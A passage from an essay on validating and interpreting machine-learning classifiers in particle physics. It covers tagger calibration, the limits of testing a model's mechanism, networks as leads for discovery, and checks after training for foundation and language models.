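They could avoid the error by measuring the efficiency separately for jets with few and many particles, but they cannot do this for every variable. The simplest ATLAS top tagger has 15 inputs, and many networks have hundreds. Dividing each of the 15 into a low and a high half gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. A million control jets spread evenly over these would leave about 30 in each, enough to measure an efficiency near 0.5 only to within 0.09.

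Studies of how a network works can help physicists decide which variables the calibration should include. If a tagger depends heavily on the number of particles, as the quark/gluon network did, that number is an obvious candidate. Alternatively, physicists can train a second classifier to estimate a correction in all the variables at once. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues warn that a correction in a few variables can improve one distribution and make another worse, while a correction in many variables can absorb the effects of a new particle and hide it.

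### The right distribution from the wrong mechanism

Cruz-Martinez and colleagues take a stricter view, that tests can show that a model matches the distribution of the data but never that it has the right mechanism. They mention the Lorentz transformations, which relate measurements made by observers in relative motion. Physicists first introduced these formulas ad hoc to fit the results of electromagnetic experiments. Einstein later derived them from simple principles, including the constant speed of light. Both versions predicted the same observations, so physicists could not use those observations to choose between them, but only Einstein's extended easily to new situations.

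Physicists don't need to know how a classifier decides as long as they use it on the kind of events they tested it on. If it accepts 60 per cent of real signal jets, 0.60 is the right number to use in the analysis, however it decides. The mechanism becomes important when the events change. ATLAS physicists checked one top tagger against real top quarks only up to 1,000 GeV. Above that, they have to assume that the tagger still behaves as it does in simulation, and they can judge that assumption better if they know what information it uses. For example, the image network's coarse pixels are a reason to expect problems at high momentum, even without a control sample there.

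Physicists can test such assumptions in part by dividing their data by a physical property, such as energy, instead of at random. They might develop a model on low-energy data and test it on high-energy data. Cosmologists do something similar when they fit a model to light from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang and use it to predict the universe's present rate of expansion. The prediction disagrees with direct measurements, and researchers still debate whether the cause is new physics or an error. Even a real discrepancy may not affect the quantity that physicists want to measure.

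The limit that Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe applies to every scientific theory, as they recognise. No number of correct predictions proves that a theory has the right mechanism, though a wrong prediction can count against it. Likewise, an explanation of a network becomes more credible when it survives a test, but it never becomes certain.

### Leads and findings

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a network's opacity matters much less when scientists treat its output as a lead to investigate. The argument relies on an old philosophical distinction between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it.

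One of the two examples is about knots. Mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometric properties and its signature, a number that comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Three of the properties contributed most to its predictions, and the mathematicians used these to formulate a conjecture. They found exceptions, revised the conjecture and proved the revised version. The network does not appear in the proof, so a reader can accept the theorem without trusting the network.

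In the other example, a network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. Researchers then compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three measures of stress that accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. Geophysicists had not considered these measures relevant. They can now test a theory based on them against earthquakes, without referring to the network.

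This argument suits searches without a specified signal, where physicists can follow up an excess with a targeted search on reserved data. It fits an ordinary tagger less well, because the tagger's efficiency remains part of the final calculation, whereas a mathematician can discard the network once the proof is complete. Duede holds that when a network's output is itself the finding, the network must in most cases be transparent, because success on test data does not meet the standards of most disciplines. Particle physicists do not follow this rule. They accept a measured efficiency with a stated uncertainty, as they would for any other part of the detector. The rule seems too strict if the control sample is good.

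Grosso and colleagues insist that physicists have to explain an excess of events. A small p-value does not distinguish a new particle from a faulty detector. In 2011, physicists at the OPERA experiment measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, and later traced the result to faulty equipment in the timing system. To explain an excess, physicists need to know where the events lie, which of their properties are unusual, and whether they coincide with a problem in one part of the detector.

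Physicists can often learn what the selected events are without studying the classifier. When CMS physicists rediscovered the top quark, they could identify the selected jets by their masses, without explaining how the network had chosen them. This works less well if the selected events differ from the background only in a complicated combination of many variables, because no simple plot would show the difference. Then an explanation of the network might be the best clue to what the events are.

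### Checks after training

Physicists can sometimes guarantee a network's behaviour through its design. If they build rotational symmetry into a network, rotating an event cannot change its score, whatever the training data contained. If they instead train an ordinary network on randomly rotated events, it learns the symmetry only approximately, and they have to measure how well. But Grosso and colleagues point out that a network that always obeys a symmetry cannot reveal that nature breaks it.

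Such guarantees become less practical as models grow, particularly for foundation models such as EveNet. Nobody can feasibly prove that an adapted foundation model will perform as expected under every relevant change in the data. Grosso and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 lecture by the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho, describe a shift from guarantees before training to checks after it.

A check after training gives a weaker kind of assurance. Suppose physicists test a model on 3,000 independent events and it never fails. If its true failure rate were 0.1 per cent, the probability of this result would be

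(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05,

so they can say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. The statement covers only events like those in the test. For a new detector setting or a new kind of signal, they need a new test. They also need one whenever they adapt the model to another task, because further training changes the function they had tested.

General models also make it harder to find an independent check. If two teams adapt the same foundation model, both may inherit an error from its original training, so their agreement would not satisfy Doboszewski and Elder's fourth condition. Models owned by companies can also be hard to inspect. Gambhir and colleagues consider a model neither interpretable nor explainable if its users cannot inspect it or learn how its owner trained it, and they think such models are often better as assistants than as scientific models. Physicists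 could still calibrate one on a control sample, but they would have to recalibrate whenever the company changed the model.

Language models that write and run whole analyses need checks on their code and reasoning as well as on their scores. In mathematics, a program called Lean can check a proof step by step, so a language model can try many ideas with little risk that a wrong one will survive. Grosso and colleagues note that physics has no equivalent, because whether an analysis is correct depends on judgements about probability and the particular experiment. They recommend a form of blind analysis, in which the language models use only simulated events until the final test. People would still have to review the code, which for a complex analysis can be as hard as writing it.
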